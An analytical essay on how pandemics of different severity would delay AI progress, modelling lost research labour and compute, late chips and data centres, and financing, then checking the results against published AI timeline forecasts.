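AI companies now depend much more on continued growth. Nolan reports that Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. That is 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, although some of the contracts last up to 20 years. The lower figure in Forlini's title comes from the company's first prospectus a week earlier, and may cover fewer kinds of commitment. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that most of these payments are fixed, but customers can leave at any time.

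Anthropic had a reserve of $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, growing about fourfold a year. If that growth continued and all revenue stopped, the reserve would pay for about 14 months of compute. Revenue would not fall to zero in any of the three scenarios, so a sudden collapse seems unlikely, though smaller companies have much less protection.

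The largest cloud companies have less spare cash than in 2020, when Alphabet's capital spending was about a third of its operating cash flow. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that combined capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. The companies must borrow, sell assets or use savings to keep building at that pace.

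Much of the money for new data centres comes from outside lenders. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* describes how an AI company signs a long lease, and banks, insurers and investment funds lend against the steady payments it promises, with the chips and buildings as security. The lenders still have to judge whether the AI company, which has no long record of stable income, will pay. Epoch AI concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute, but it assumed normal credit markets.

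If lenders were afraid to lend for a few months, computing investment could therefore suffer more in 2027 than it did in 2020. Work on sites with signed loans would mostly continue, but new sites would be delayed. As with construction, the effect on computing capacity would appear a year or more later.

### When extra demand speeds up AI

Extra demand can increase research if it brings in money and more chips are available. Forlini reports that Anthropic earned a little over two dollars in the second quarter for each dollar it spent on compute. At that ratio, the extra 20 units of customer use in the earlier example would bring in enough to rent at least 40 units at the usual price. Ignoring other costs, this would raise research from 40 units to 80, which is 20 more than before the extra demand. If rents doubled in the emergency, the developer could only restore research to 60. If no chips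 were available to rent, research would stay at 40 however much customers paid.

To support more investment, the new users would also have to pay. Many people who start using a chatbot during a lockdown would choose a free version, which uses the developer's compute and earns little revenue. Developers would therefore probably limit free use first, as Microsoft did in 2020.

| | Companies can borrow | Credit fails |
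|---|---|---|
| **More chips are available** | Revenue and loans buy chips, and research speeds up | Rents fall, and companies with cash can expand |
| **The supply of chips is fixed** | Customers take chips from research, or prices rise | Research depends on existing chips, and new sites stop |

A recession could help research for a short time. If customers used a quarter less compute, the developer in the example could move 10 units to research and increase it by 17%. It would have to keep paying for those chips with less revenue, so it could not do this indefinitely, but it might manage for long enough to support a software-driven takeoff that took less than a year. The cancelled orders would do more harm to a takeoff that needed new hardware.

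### Demand and investment in each scenario

No pandemic has yet tested demand for AI chatbots and agents. The estimates below assume that demand from customers and governments rises by 10%, 25% or 50% above its previous trend. The middle value is slightly higher than the growth in European internet traffic in 2020, because companies with absent staff might rent more AI agents. Developers use research chips to serve none, half or 80% of the extra demand, and begin with an even split between research and customers. The first-year loss is then

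*gf* × *t*/12,

where *t* is the number of months before new capacity or falling demand ends the squeeze. As before, each cell gives a low, middle and high value, and the losses are rounded to the nearest five points. The spending figures are judgements.

| | COVID-like | 1918-like | Essential-services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the squeeze, in months | 2, 4, 6 | 4, 8, 12 | 9, 9, 9 |
| **Research compute lost to other users in the first year** | **0%, 5%, 20%** | **0%, 10%, 40%** | **0%, 10%, 30%** |
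| **Change in spending on new capacity in the second year** | **+10%, 0%, −20%** | **0%, −15%, −40%** | **−10%, −30%, −60%** |

In the **COVID-like** scenario, new chips arrive nearly on time and soon relieve the shortage. Spending could rise if governments repeated their 2020 support, or fall if lenders became cautious. Meta's capital spending fell by about 12% in 2023, so a 20% fall across the industry would be deeper and broader.

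In a 1918-like pandemic, the shortage of computing capacity lasts longer because chips and data centres arrive later. The 40% loss would occur only if a developer served most of a very large surge in demand for a whole year without finding new capacity, which few would choose to do. Spending falls in the middle case because lenders face both a recession and uncertainty about when the next wave will come.

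In the **essential-services** scenario, many customers are offline for the first three months, and the loss of electricity matters far more than competition for chips. Demand for computing power starts to strain supply when services return and people need it to restart businesses, hospitals and supply chains. Governments would probably claim some of it first. Lenders would also have to finance repairs to the rest of the economy, so AI data centres could wait longest for new funding.

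## Combining the losses into a delay

A company that loses 20% of its research output for a year may reach its next milestone more or less than 2.4 months (20% of a year) late. New chips may help it catch up, or a chip shortage may hold it back long after its staff have returned. A forecaster needs a rule for converting the earlier percentages of lost work into months of delay, and needs to know when that rule fails.

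### The basic rule

Suppose that the speed of AI progress depends only on how advanced AI already is:

d*A*/d*t* = *g*(*A*)

Here *A* is the level of AI technology, and *g* can be any positive function, including one that makes progress accelerate sharply. A pandemic slows progress by a fraction *x* for *D* months. In that time, developers advance only as far as they would normally have advanced in (1 − *x*)*D* months. Afterwards they follow the original path from the level they have reached, so they reach every later milestone late by

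delay = *xD*.

A 25% slowdown for six months therefore causes a delay of 1.5 months, however strong the feedback loop is. Early losses compound, so a rival that escaped the outbreak would have a growing lead in capability, but its lead in months would stay the same. In the takeoff that Chan and colleagues' averaged estimates imply, the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months and the fifth takes 1.5. A developer that is 1.5 months late is therefore a third of a doubling behind at first and a whole doubling behind by the fifth.

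If the slowdown lasts until the milestone, *D* depends on *x*, and a milestone that is *T* months away at normal speed arrives *xT*/(1 − *x*) months late. With a 25% slowdown, a milestone six months away arrives two months late.

The *x* in the rule is a loss of speed, which can be smaller than the loss of research. Tadepalli uses a standard equation for progress,

d*A*/d*t* = δ*R*^λ*A*^(1 − β),

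where *R* is research output, β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, and is lower when researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.5, losing 25% of research slows progress by only 13%, because some of the missing work would have been duplicated anyway. The examples below use λ = 1, so they may overstate the delay.

### Chips that arrive regardless

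The rule assumes that everything that speeds up research comes from AI progress itself. But companies also buy chips and hire people, often on schedules they fixed years earlier. If those inputs keep growing during the pandemic, the equation becomes

d*A*/d*t* = *h*(*t*)*g*(*A*),

where *h*(*t*) is the contribution of outside inputs at time *t*. A developer can later make up the lost work with larger inputs, so the delay shrinks to about *xD* multiplied by *h* during the pandemic and divided by *h* at the milestone.

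METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives values for estimating how fast *h* grows. In the model, compute grows 2.6-fold a year and human research labour doubles every year until 2029. Both contribute to research, each with its own exponent. At the midpoints of METR's ranges for these exponents, *h* grows about 2.2-fold a year. A delay of 1.5 months would then shrink to 0.7 months for a milestone a year later, and to 0.3 months for one two years later. These figures are rough, because METR describes the parameter values as "basically educated guesses".

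The length of the delay depends on why progress later speeds up. Suppose progress is ten times faster two years after the pandemic. If it is faster because AI systems improved themselves, the delay is still 1.5 months, because those improvements also came 1.5 months late. If it is faster because the developer received ten times as many chips on schedule, the delay is less than a week.

### Installed chips and late deliveries

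When chips don't arrive on schedule, the developer still has those it already owns. Let *G* be the factor by which its stock of computing power would normally grow in a year, and *y* the share of that year's deliveries that is missing at the end. The stock is then behind its planned path by

12 × [1 − ln(1 + (*G* − 1)(1 − *y*))/ln *G*] months.

At METR's growth rate of 2.6x per year, losing 20% of deliveries leaves the company with 12% less computing power than planned, which puts it 1.6 months behind. Losing 5% of deliveries puts it 0.4 months behind, and losing 45% puts it 4.1 months behind.

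A slower-growing company would be missing fewer chips but would take longer to make up the shortfall. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that the dollar value of OpenAI's computing stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year in 2025. At that rate, losing 20% of deliveries leaves the stock 11% smaller than planned and 1.8 months behind schedule.

The delay shrinks further because some deliveries are only postponed. In the middle 1918-like case, 20% of the first year's deliveries don't arrive on time, but about half of those arrive later. If factories also return to their planned output, the company is only 0.3 months behind by the end of the second year.

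### Projects never started and lasting losses

Starting fewer projects during a pandemic could add to the delay. In 2020, the number of projects scientists started fell by a larger percentage than their working hours. If an AI company's new projects fall by 10 percentage points more than its working hours for six months, it could lose up to another 0.6 months of research. The loss would appear only when the missing projects would have finished. It would probably be smaller than 0.6 months, because AI agents can start many projects quickly once people return.

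A permanent loss causes a delay that keeps growing. If deaths and long illness reduce a company's research speed by 3% and it never replaces the missing staff, a milestone 24 months away arrives about three weeks late, and later milestones are delayed more. Hiring replacements would stop the delay from growing.

Lost credit takes longer to affect computing power. In the middle 1918-like case, spending on new capacity falls by 15% in the second year. If deliveries fall by the same share a year later, the stock of computing power ends the third year another 1.2 months behind. In the middle essential-services case, the 30% fall in spending adds 2.6 months. Milestones in the first two years would be mostly unaffected.

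### Lessons from deliberate pauses

Forecasters have modelled several deliberate slowdowns of AI development, with differing results. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, it delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

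The delay is so short because other research continues. By the basic rule, the pause is equivalent to slowing all progress by about 6% for six weeks. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. Even so, if a pandemic held up a large training run for six weeks but experiments continued, it would probably delay AI progress by much less than six weeks.

Amodei also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new frontier model for research on more capable AI. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model and finds that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. The delay is longer than the wait because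 the company has to wait again for each new model. In a pandemic, a lasting loss of staff would be more like this waiting period, and a single wave of illness more like the pause.

Cutting research compute has a much larger effect. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting research on AI capabilities to 15% of a company's compute. By its rough estimate, a limit that began in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In its illustrative example, a company uses 64% of its compute for such research, so the limit would cut research compute by 77%. If the explosion would otherwise have been nine months away, a one-year delay means that progress slows by 57% on average. The slowdown may be smaller than the cut because speed falls less than proportionally with compute, or because growth in the company's total compute offsets part of the cut.

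### When progress follows compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make compute much more important. They measure capability by METR's time horizon, the length of software task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long it takes a skilled person. Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. Their model has two equations:

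*Y* = *F*(*AC*)

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1 − β)*E*^λ

In the first equation, the time horizon *Y* depends on training compute *C* multiplied by algorithm quality *A*. In the second, algorithms improve through experiments, which use compute *E*. The exponents β and λ play the same roles as in Tadepalli's equation. Research labour does not appear, because Whitfill and colleagues assume experimental compute is the limit on new algorithms.

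When experimental compute grows steadily, the growth rate of *A* settles at λ/β times the growth rate of *E*. If training and experiments each take a constant share of research compute, then

growth of *Y* = γ(1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute,

where γ is the percentage rise in the time horizon from 1% more training compute. Whitfill and colleagues argue that γ is constant, because the time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates. Halving the growth of compute would therefore halve the growth of the time horizon. A 20% fall in compute growth for 12 months would delay later milestones by 2.4 months.

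They tested whether γ is constant by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, since models in one family share nearly the same algorithms. After they allowed for differences between families and benchmarks, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation in time horizon. But the gains levelled off for the largest models, though less so after they adjusted for how efficiently each model was trained. If returns to compute do diminish, a lasting slowdown would cause longer delays. In their forecast, the delay in reaching a one-week time horizon rises from two years to seven.

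OpenAI projects that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. If that slowdown lasts, a one-month time horizon would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and later milestones would be delayed by more because more of the progress toward them would happen at the slower pace. A pandemic that slowed compute growth for only one year would instead delay later milestones by a fixed amount.

In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to their model. They use Ho and Whitfill's estimate that labour has about two-thirds of the weight in algorithmic research at OpenAI, where staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year. If only compute growth halves, the growth of the time horizon falls by about 45% instead of 50%. A severe pandemic would probably slow both compute and staff growth, which would bring the reduction back towards 50%.

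The model assumes that no software-driven takeoff occurs. If AI researchers could speed up progress without more compute, capability growth would no longer be proportional to compute growth. Whitfill and colleagues say their results apply only until such a takeoff begins. The model is therefore useful for estimating the delay if the pandemic begins before then, or if experiments turn out to be the main limit on research.

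### A first estimate for each scenario

The simplest calculation divides progress equally between hardware and software. The delay is then half the software delay plus half the hardware delay. In the COVID-like scenario, suppose research output falls by 10% for six months and compute growth falls by 20% for 12 months:

0.5 × 0.10 × 6 + 0.5 × 0.20 × 12 = 1.5 months

| | COVID-like | 1918-like | Essential-services |
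|---|---|---|---|
| Research output | 10% lower for 6 months | 25% lower for 6 months | Stops for 3 months |
| Compute growth | 20% lower for 12 months | 50% lower for 12 months | Stops for 15 months |
| Delay if hardware and software each supply half of progress | 1.5 months | 3.75 months | 9 months |
| Delay if progress follows compute alone | 2.4 months | 6 months | 15 months |

In the essential-services scenario, all progress stops for three months, which causes a three-month delay. Compute growth then stays at zero for another 12 months while research continues, which adds six months if hardware supplies half of progress.

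An equal split between hardware and algorithms is reasonable, but the evidence allows others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, which attributes 58% of progress to hardware. METR's model assumes 2.6-fold growth in compute and fivefold growth in efficiency, which attributes 37% to hardware. The delay from a 1918-like pandemic would be 4.1 months with the first split and 3.2 months with the second.

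### Better values

The compute assumptions in the first estimate are pessimistic. If a company's stock of compute normally grows 2.6-fold a year, cutting its growth by 20% means losing 28% of the year's deliveries, and cutting it by 50% means losing 62%. The middle estimates of the loss for chips were only 5% in the COVID-like scenario and 20% in the 1918-like scenario, but buildings and electricity could take longer to recover.

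The next table uses the earlier estimates instead. Each cell gives low, middle and high values, and the losses are averages for the first year.

| | COVID-like | 1918-like | Essential-services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research labour lost | 3%, 8%, 19% | 7%, 16%, 29% | 13%, 24%, 43% |
| Research compute lost | 0%, 5%, 21% | 0%, 11%, 42% | 5%, 24%, 48% |
| Software delay, in months | 0.2, 0.8, 2.4 | 0.4, 1.6, 4.3 | 1.1, 2.9, 5.4 |
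| Hardware delay, in months | 0, 1, 4½ | 1, 3, 7½ | 3, 5, 10 |
| **Combined delay, in months** | **0, 1, 3½** | **½, 2½, 6** | **2, 4, 7½** |

**Research labour** is the loss of human research output, reduced to allow for work that AI agents can continue. In the middle 1918-like case, a 20% loss of human research output reduces total research by 13% to 19%. The table applies the same proportions to the other scenarios.

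**Research compute** combines the chips lost to customers and governments with those that stop running. It excludes late deliveries, which the hardware delay covers.

For the **software delay**, labour and compute have equal weight, so the loss of speed is

1 − √[(1 − labour lost)(1 − compute lost)].

Equal weights are a compromise between the 12% to 35% that METR gives labour and the two-thirds that Whitfill and colleagues give it. The result is multiplied by 12 months.

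The **hardware delay** is the longer of the chip delay and the data-centre delay, because a company needs both chips and data centres. In the middle 1918-like case, chips are 1.6 months late and data centres open three months late, so the hardware delay is three months.

The estimated essential-services delay falls the most, from nine months to four. The first estimate assumed that compute would not grow at all for 15 months, but the earlier sections suggest that some factories and building sites would recover within the first year. A collapse in lending could still justify the nine-month estimate for milestones several years away.

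The combined figures suit milestones about a year after the outbreak begins. They may be slightly too low if chip delays also restrict experiments, since the calculation counts those delays only in the hardware half. If progress depends only on compute, the middle hardware delays of one, three and five months are better estimates.

### Timing relative to takeoff

The same pandemic would cause a longer or shorter delay depending on when it began. The table gives middle estimates, rounded to the nearest half month.

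| Pandemic begins | COVID-like | 1918-like | Essential-services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI research is automated | 1 | 2½ | 4 |
| During a software-driven takeoff | ½ | 1½ | 3 |
| When growth depends on factories and robots | 2 | 4 | 6 |

**Before AI research is automated.** Progress still needs both people and new chips, so the combined delay from the previous table applies. The software part of that delay shrinks over time if chips and recruits keep arriving. Any delay that remains when a takeoff begins postpones the whole takeoff. This period may be nearly over. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that in 2027 a company will probably have automated researchers it would rather keep than the world's best human team. If a pandemic spans that point, a forecaster should calculate *xD* separately for the months before and after it, and add the results.

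**During a software-driven takeoff**, late chips and unfinished data centres no longer matter much, so the main risk is losing the use of installed chips. If research speed falls in proportion to research compute, the middle losses of 5%, 11% and 24% cause delays of 0.6, 1.3 and 2.9 months over a year. A shorter takeoff might end before the pandemic did, which would reduce the delay in the milder scenarios. In the essential-services scenario, most of the computing loss comes in the first three months, so even a short takeoff could lose almost two months.

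The returns to research effort, *r*, determine whether such a takeoff can continue without new chips. Tadepalli estimates two kinds of return, one for how quickly AI takes over more research tasks and one for how quickly a fixed stock of chips can do more work on the tasks AI already performs. Both must be above 1 for progress to keep accelerating. The first is probably high enough, at 3.45. The second is only 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. A takeoff occurs in 49% of the simulations.

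The value of *r* matters when chip deliveries stop, though it does not change the basic *xD* delay. In the long run, each doubling of total research effort multiplies the growth rate of AI technology by 2^(*r* − 1). With *r* = 1.07, progress speeds up by 5% per doubling, so a company can continue on its installed chips. With *r* = 0.45, progress slows by about a third per doubling, and the takeoff would have to wait for more chips or people. In that case, a pandemic that stopped chip deliveries could delay the takeoff by far more than the delay given in the table.

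The delay would also be uneven across the takeoff. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* finds that a constant percentage cut in research compute adds most of its extra time at relatively low capability levels, which normally take longest to pass through. In the takeoff described earlier, a 25% slowdown adds 1.5 months to the first doubling but only half a month to the fifth. Safety researchers might therefore gain little extra time with the most advanced systems, where they would need it most.

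**When growth depends on factories and robots.** The basic rule also works well here, because a late round of factories delays the next by the same number of months. The estimates of two, four and six months come from the earlier data centre calculation, but without the slack that let some work run late. A continuous build-out would have little slack, because builders would use each factory as soon as they finished it.

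Catching up would also be expensive. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, includes extra costs for expanding computing and other physical capital quickly. It also makes investment depend on economic output, so a recession would reduce the money for the next round of construction. Still, a four-month delay is about 6% of a six-year build-out.

### The assumption that matters most

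We can find the most important assumption by changing one input at a time in the middle 1918-like case, where the delay is 2.3 months before rounding.

| Input | Range | Delay, in months |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware delay | 1 to 7½ months | 1.3 to 4.6 |
| Hardware's share of progress | 0% to 100% | 1.6 to 3.0 |
| Research compute lost | 0% to 42% | 2.0 to 3.3 |
| Research labour lost | 7% to 29% | 2.0 to 2.7 |
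| Labour's weight in research | 20% to 67% | 2.2 to 2.4 |

The delay to new computing capacity matters most, so forecasters should spend more time on construction schedules and power equipment than on refining their estimates of the absence rate among researchers. The exception is a fully software-driven takeoff, where the loss of research compute matters most.

Other assumptions matter more for the date of a takeoff than for the delay. METR found that its forecast was most sensitive to how quickly ideas get harder to find and how quickly AI takes over research tasks. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) changed one assumption about how fast AI learns to judge which results have real value, and the predicted date for AI that outperforms top experts moved from February 2029 to June 2027. This 20-month difference is larger than any pandemic delay estimated here. Forecasters should therefore estimate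 the delay by running the same model with and without the pandemic, rather than by comparing dates from different models.

Most such models don't include the effects of a pandemic, so the user has to add them. For instance, ronbodkin's model fixes compute growth at about 180% a year, which ronbodkin considers reasonable over about two years unless markets crash. Changing only the number of researchers in a model like this would leave out the slowdown in compute growth, which is probably the largest part of the delay.

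### Common errors in combining losses

- **Adding delays that run in parallel.** In the middle 1918-like case, software is 1.6 months behind, chips 1.6 months and data centres three months. Adding them gives more than six months instead of 2.3.
- **Counting demand twice.** Suppose a developer orders 100 chips. Factory closures cost it 20, and a cloud company keeps another 10 to serve its own customers. The developer is short of 30 chips, and this figure already includes the extra demand. A forecaster who starts with the shortage of 30 and then subtracts 10 for demand has counted those chips twice.
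- **Treating postponed chips as lost.** If the missing 20% of first-year deliveries in the 1918-like case never arrived, the company would still be 0.6 months behind at the end of the second year. If half of them arrive late, it is only 0.3 months behind.

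## Checking the result against published forecasts

Few forecasts of AI progress mention pandemics. The fullest published treatment estimates the chance of missing a deadline rather than the length of the delay in months, and newer models don't include pandemics as a main input. A forecaster can still check a result against both, after working out what each number measures.

### A forecast from 2023

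Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, estimated a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI (artificial general intelligence) by 2043, meaning AI that can do nearly all valuable work for no more than human labor costs. They split the question into ten steps, estimated the probability of each assuming the earlier ones had succeeded, and multiplied the results. Five steps are technical, such as inventing cheap robots. The other five require that regulation, caution by the AI systems themselves, war, pandemics and depressions don't delay transformative AGI past 2043.

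They put the chance of avoiding such a miss because of a pandemic at 90%. Removing that step raises their answer only from 0.40% to 0.44%, so their headline hardly depends on it. They list five ways a severe pandemic could delay AI:

- It could cause a recession or depression.
- It could reduce investment in new fabs.
- Lockdowns, closed borders and staff shortages could tangle the chip supply chain.
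- It could kill key researchers.
- It could make the surviving researchers less productive.

The list leaves out customers who compete with researchers for computing power, as well as data centres and their power supply, which cause much of the hardware delay calculated earlier. It also leaves out ways a pandemic could speed up AI development. Elsewhere in the paper, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders remark that companies didn't reconsider remote work and video calls until the COVID-19 pandemic, although the business case had been much the same in 2019. A new pandemic could push companies to adopt AI agents in the same way, and the revenue might pay for more research.

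For natural pandemics, they start from a yearly risk of about 1% of a pandemic as deadly as that of 1918, which they take from *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021). Over 20 years, that gives

1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%.

Most such pandemics would not make AI miss the deadline, in their judgement. Vaccines might contain the disease, the delay might be short, or AI might arrive first. They settle on a 5% chance of a miss. For engineered pandemics, expert forecasts suggested a risk of 2% to 6%. They halved this range to allow for pandemics that come too late to matter, doubled it to allow for AI and biotechnology that could help attackers, and chose 5% as a compromise. The chance of avoiding both kinds of miss is then

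0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90.

### Testing the 90%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that their 90% figure is "hard to root in hard quantitative analysis" and that readers may reasonably disagree. Their table of expert forecasts also seems to contain an error. It lists a yearly risk of about 2% for a COVID-like pandemic and a 66.8% chance of one within 20 years. At 2% a year, the chance over 20 years is about 33%, and 66.8% is the chance that no such pandemic happens. The error doesn't affect the 90% figure, but anyone who reuses the 66.8% will overstate the risk by a factor of two.

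The forecasts in the table also disagree about a 1918-like pandemic. In a 2022 tournament, about 30 experienced forecasters and subject experts gave a median 3% chance that a natural pandemic would kill at least 1% of humanity by 2050. That is about 2% over 20 years, roughly an eighth of the 18% above. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say the gap exists because the tournament asked about pandemics worse than 1918's, but they put the 1918 death toll at about 1% of humanity, which is the tournament's threshold. If the tournament forecast is right, their 5% chance of a miss is higher than the chance of such a pandemic.

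The figures also imply a length for the delay. If 18% of futures contain a 1918-like pandemic, and in 5% of futures such a pandemic causes a missed deadline, then about 28% of these pandemics cause a miss. Suppose AI that would otherwise have met the deadline is equally likely to arrive at any time in the five years before it. A delay of *d* months then pushes *d*/60 of the arrivals past the deadline, so a 28% share requires a delay of about 17 months. The earlier middle estimate for a 1918-like pandemic was 2½ months, or four months if growth depends on factories and robots.

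The same delay can also look important or trivial depending on the deadline. The table applies a 2½-month delay and the 18% risk to three assumptions about when AI would otherwise arrive.

| Arrivals spread evenly over | Share that a 2½-month delay pushes past the deadline | Chance of a miss because of a 1918-like pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| The last year | 21% | 3.8% |
| The last five years | 4% | 0.8% |
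| All 20 years | 1% | 0.2% |

A delay counts as a derailment only if it pushes AI past the deadline. A one-month delay would therefore count if AI were due in December 2042, but a five-year delay would not if AI were due in 2030. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raise the chance of avoiding such a delay to 95% when they move the deadline to 2100, because even a delay of decades could leave enough time.

They expected transformative AGI to arrive near the end of the 20 years, if it arrived in time at all. They advise anyone who expects it within 5 or 10 years to use much lower chances of derailment. Some forecasters now expect major milestones much sooner. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than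 stop using AI for their work, which is a much lower bar than transformative AGI. At a yearly risk of 1%, the chance that a 1918-like pandemic begins within two years is 2%. A forecaster with a deadline that close should therefore put the chance that a natural pandemic won't make them miss it at 98% or more, instead of 95%.

### Readers' objections

Several readers objected to the method of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* in the online discussion of the paper. One suspected a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which a long enough list of steps makes almost any event look improbable. Another pointed out that some steps, such as cheap AI and mass production of chips, tend to succeed together, so the chance of both is higher than the product of their separate chances. A third reader defended the method, noting that the case against it rested on two examples and that businesses often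 use it successfully to predict how many customers will complete a purchase.

The authors agreed that the steps are strongly correlated but replied that their estimates allow for this. For instance, they would have put the chance of a massive increase in chip production much lower than 46% if they had not assumed success in the earlier steps.

That answer works better for chips than for pandemics. Causing a recession is one of the five ways a pandemic could delay AI, but a severe depression is also a separate step, so the same slump could be counted twice. When a reader objected that such steps overlap, the reply was that the worst wars, pandemics and recessions of the past century seem fairly independent. But the 1918 influenza spread during a world war, and COVID-19 caused the 2020 recession.

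Another reader questioned the timing. The five technical steps have only about a 1% chance of all succeeding by 2043, so if they do, it will probably be just before the deadline. That would leave little time for anything to derail AI afterwards, yet the other five steps imply a 62% chance of derailment. Parts of the paper assume AGI already exists when someone engineers a pandemic, so the reader doubted that the 10% for pandemics could include one in 2025 that disrupts progress towards AGI.

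The authors replied that derailments happen before transformative AGI, in a world that would otherwise have reached it in time. An earlier and more expensive form of AGI might already exist by then. This makes the multiplication coherent, but the 90% then applies only to worlds on course to meet the deadline, so it is not a general forecast of how a pandemic would affect AI.

The same reader proposed adding events that could speed AI up, such as an international race or an investment boom. Giving three such events a 1% chance each would raise the 0.4% estimate almost tenfold. The authors accepted that including them would give much higher numbers. The objection also applies to pandemics, since a list of only derailments leaves out the ways a pandemic might speed AI up.

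Readers also disagreed about recessions. One saw no sign that past financial crises had slowed the growth of AI models or the improvement of chess programs, and guessed that one crisis in ten would derail transformative AI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume that half of depressions would, and point out that American patent applications fell by over 40% in the Great Depression. That reader's evidence comes mostly from years when AI research was cheap and needed little outside credit, so it may understate the damage a crisis would do.

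### Pandemics in newer models

In GATE, the economic model described earlier, investment pays for computing power, and the resulting automation pays for more investment. Epoch AI's documentation describes three optional extensions for investor uncertainty, workers' ability to move between tasks, and the wider benefits of research. None represents a pandemic, but a user could approximate one by reducing investment or making new computing capacity more expensive.

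GATE is better for predicting whether a pandemic would speed up or slow down AI progress than for estimating by how many months. Epoch AI warns that the model's numbers are much less reliable than its general patterns, and that some settings cause calculation errors. It recommends changing the settings slightly to see whether an odd result persists. A two-month delay from a pandemic could easily be smaller than such an error.

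The AI Futures Project's model is more useful here because it represents AI research directly. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) divides progress into three stages. AI first automates coding, then learns to choose research directions and experiments as well as the best human researchers, and finally improves itself without them. The model's inputs include computing power and human labour, and its growth assumptions account for limits on chip production, investment, recruitment and energy. A pandemic would affect the same inputs, although it is not one of the listed limits.

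The table shows the closest inputs in both models. A user should change them only for as long as the disruption lasts, because a permanent change would represent a permanent loss.

| Effect of the pandemic | Closest input in GATE | Closest input in the AI Futures model |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers are absent | Progress in algorithms | Human research labour |
| Customers take computing power | Computing power for training | Computing power for experiments |
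| Chips and data centres are late | Cost of expanding capacity | Growth of total computing power |
| Lenders withdraw | Investment | Growth of computing power in later years |

Forecasters also use judgement to adjust a model's output. Eli Lifland moved the median date for automated coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for data shortages. Such a broad allowance may already cover some outside shocks, so adding a pandemic delay to the model's own output is safer than adding it to an adjusted date.

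*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a change that makes a pandemic easier to represent. The model now simulates the leading company's training run explicitly, so it can estimate the effect of policies that reduce the computing power available for AI development. A user could enter the computing power lost in a pandemic in the same way. The forecasts now also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. According to the update, earlier documents had implied an allowance for non-technical slowdowns, but the forecasters had not thought much about it, and some had assumed there was no allowance.

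The revision could mislead someone who updates it during a pandemic. One of its three methods for predicting automated coding uses the leading AI company's revenue as a sign of how capable its models are. A lockdown could bring in many new customers, which would move the predicted date closer even if the models hadn't improved.

Comparing forecasts from before and after an outbreak would not reveal the delay either. Kokotajlo's median moved by more than a year in about three months without a pandemic. The Q2.5 update also estimates that, depending on the measures used, AI has progressed at 70% to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, a scenario the group published in 2025. In the middle estimate, a 1918-like pandemic slows research by about 13%, which would be hard to detect within a range that wide.

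### The complaint about omitted shocks

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* criticizes AI forecasters for seldom mentioning the outside shocks they leave out. It says a model can reasonably omit a war over Taiwan, but forecasters should state the omission clearly and estimate the risk if it is significant. At the time of publication, the prediction market Manifold gave a 37% chance of an invasion before 2030. The AI Futures Project's forecasts, including those adjusted by judgement, did not mention a conflict.

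Kokotajlo replied that the post misrepresented the group's timelines, and its author corrected the passage. The reply did not address the omission. The 2026 revision partly addresses it by stating that the forecasts assume no slowdown, but it gives no probability for a war or a pandemic.

Omitting pandemics from a forecast matters much less than omitting Taiwan. Suppose the yearly risk is 1% for a 1918-like pandemic and 2% for a COVID-like one, with middle estimates of the delay at 2½ months and one month. Over three years, these risks add only about four days to the average forecast. The post cites an estimate that other chipmakers would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. If AI progress ran at half speed for those 20 months, the delay would be ten months, and a 37% risk of that delay would add nearly four months to the average.

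A forecaster can therefore leave pandemics out of a central forecast and say so in a sentence. But someone planning for a pandemic needs to know how long the delay would be if one occurred, and the four-day average would badly mislead them.

### A different lesson from COVID-19

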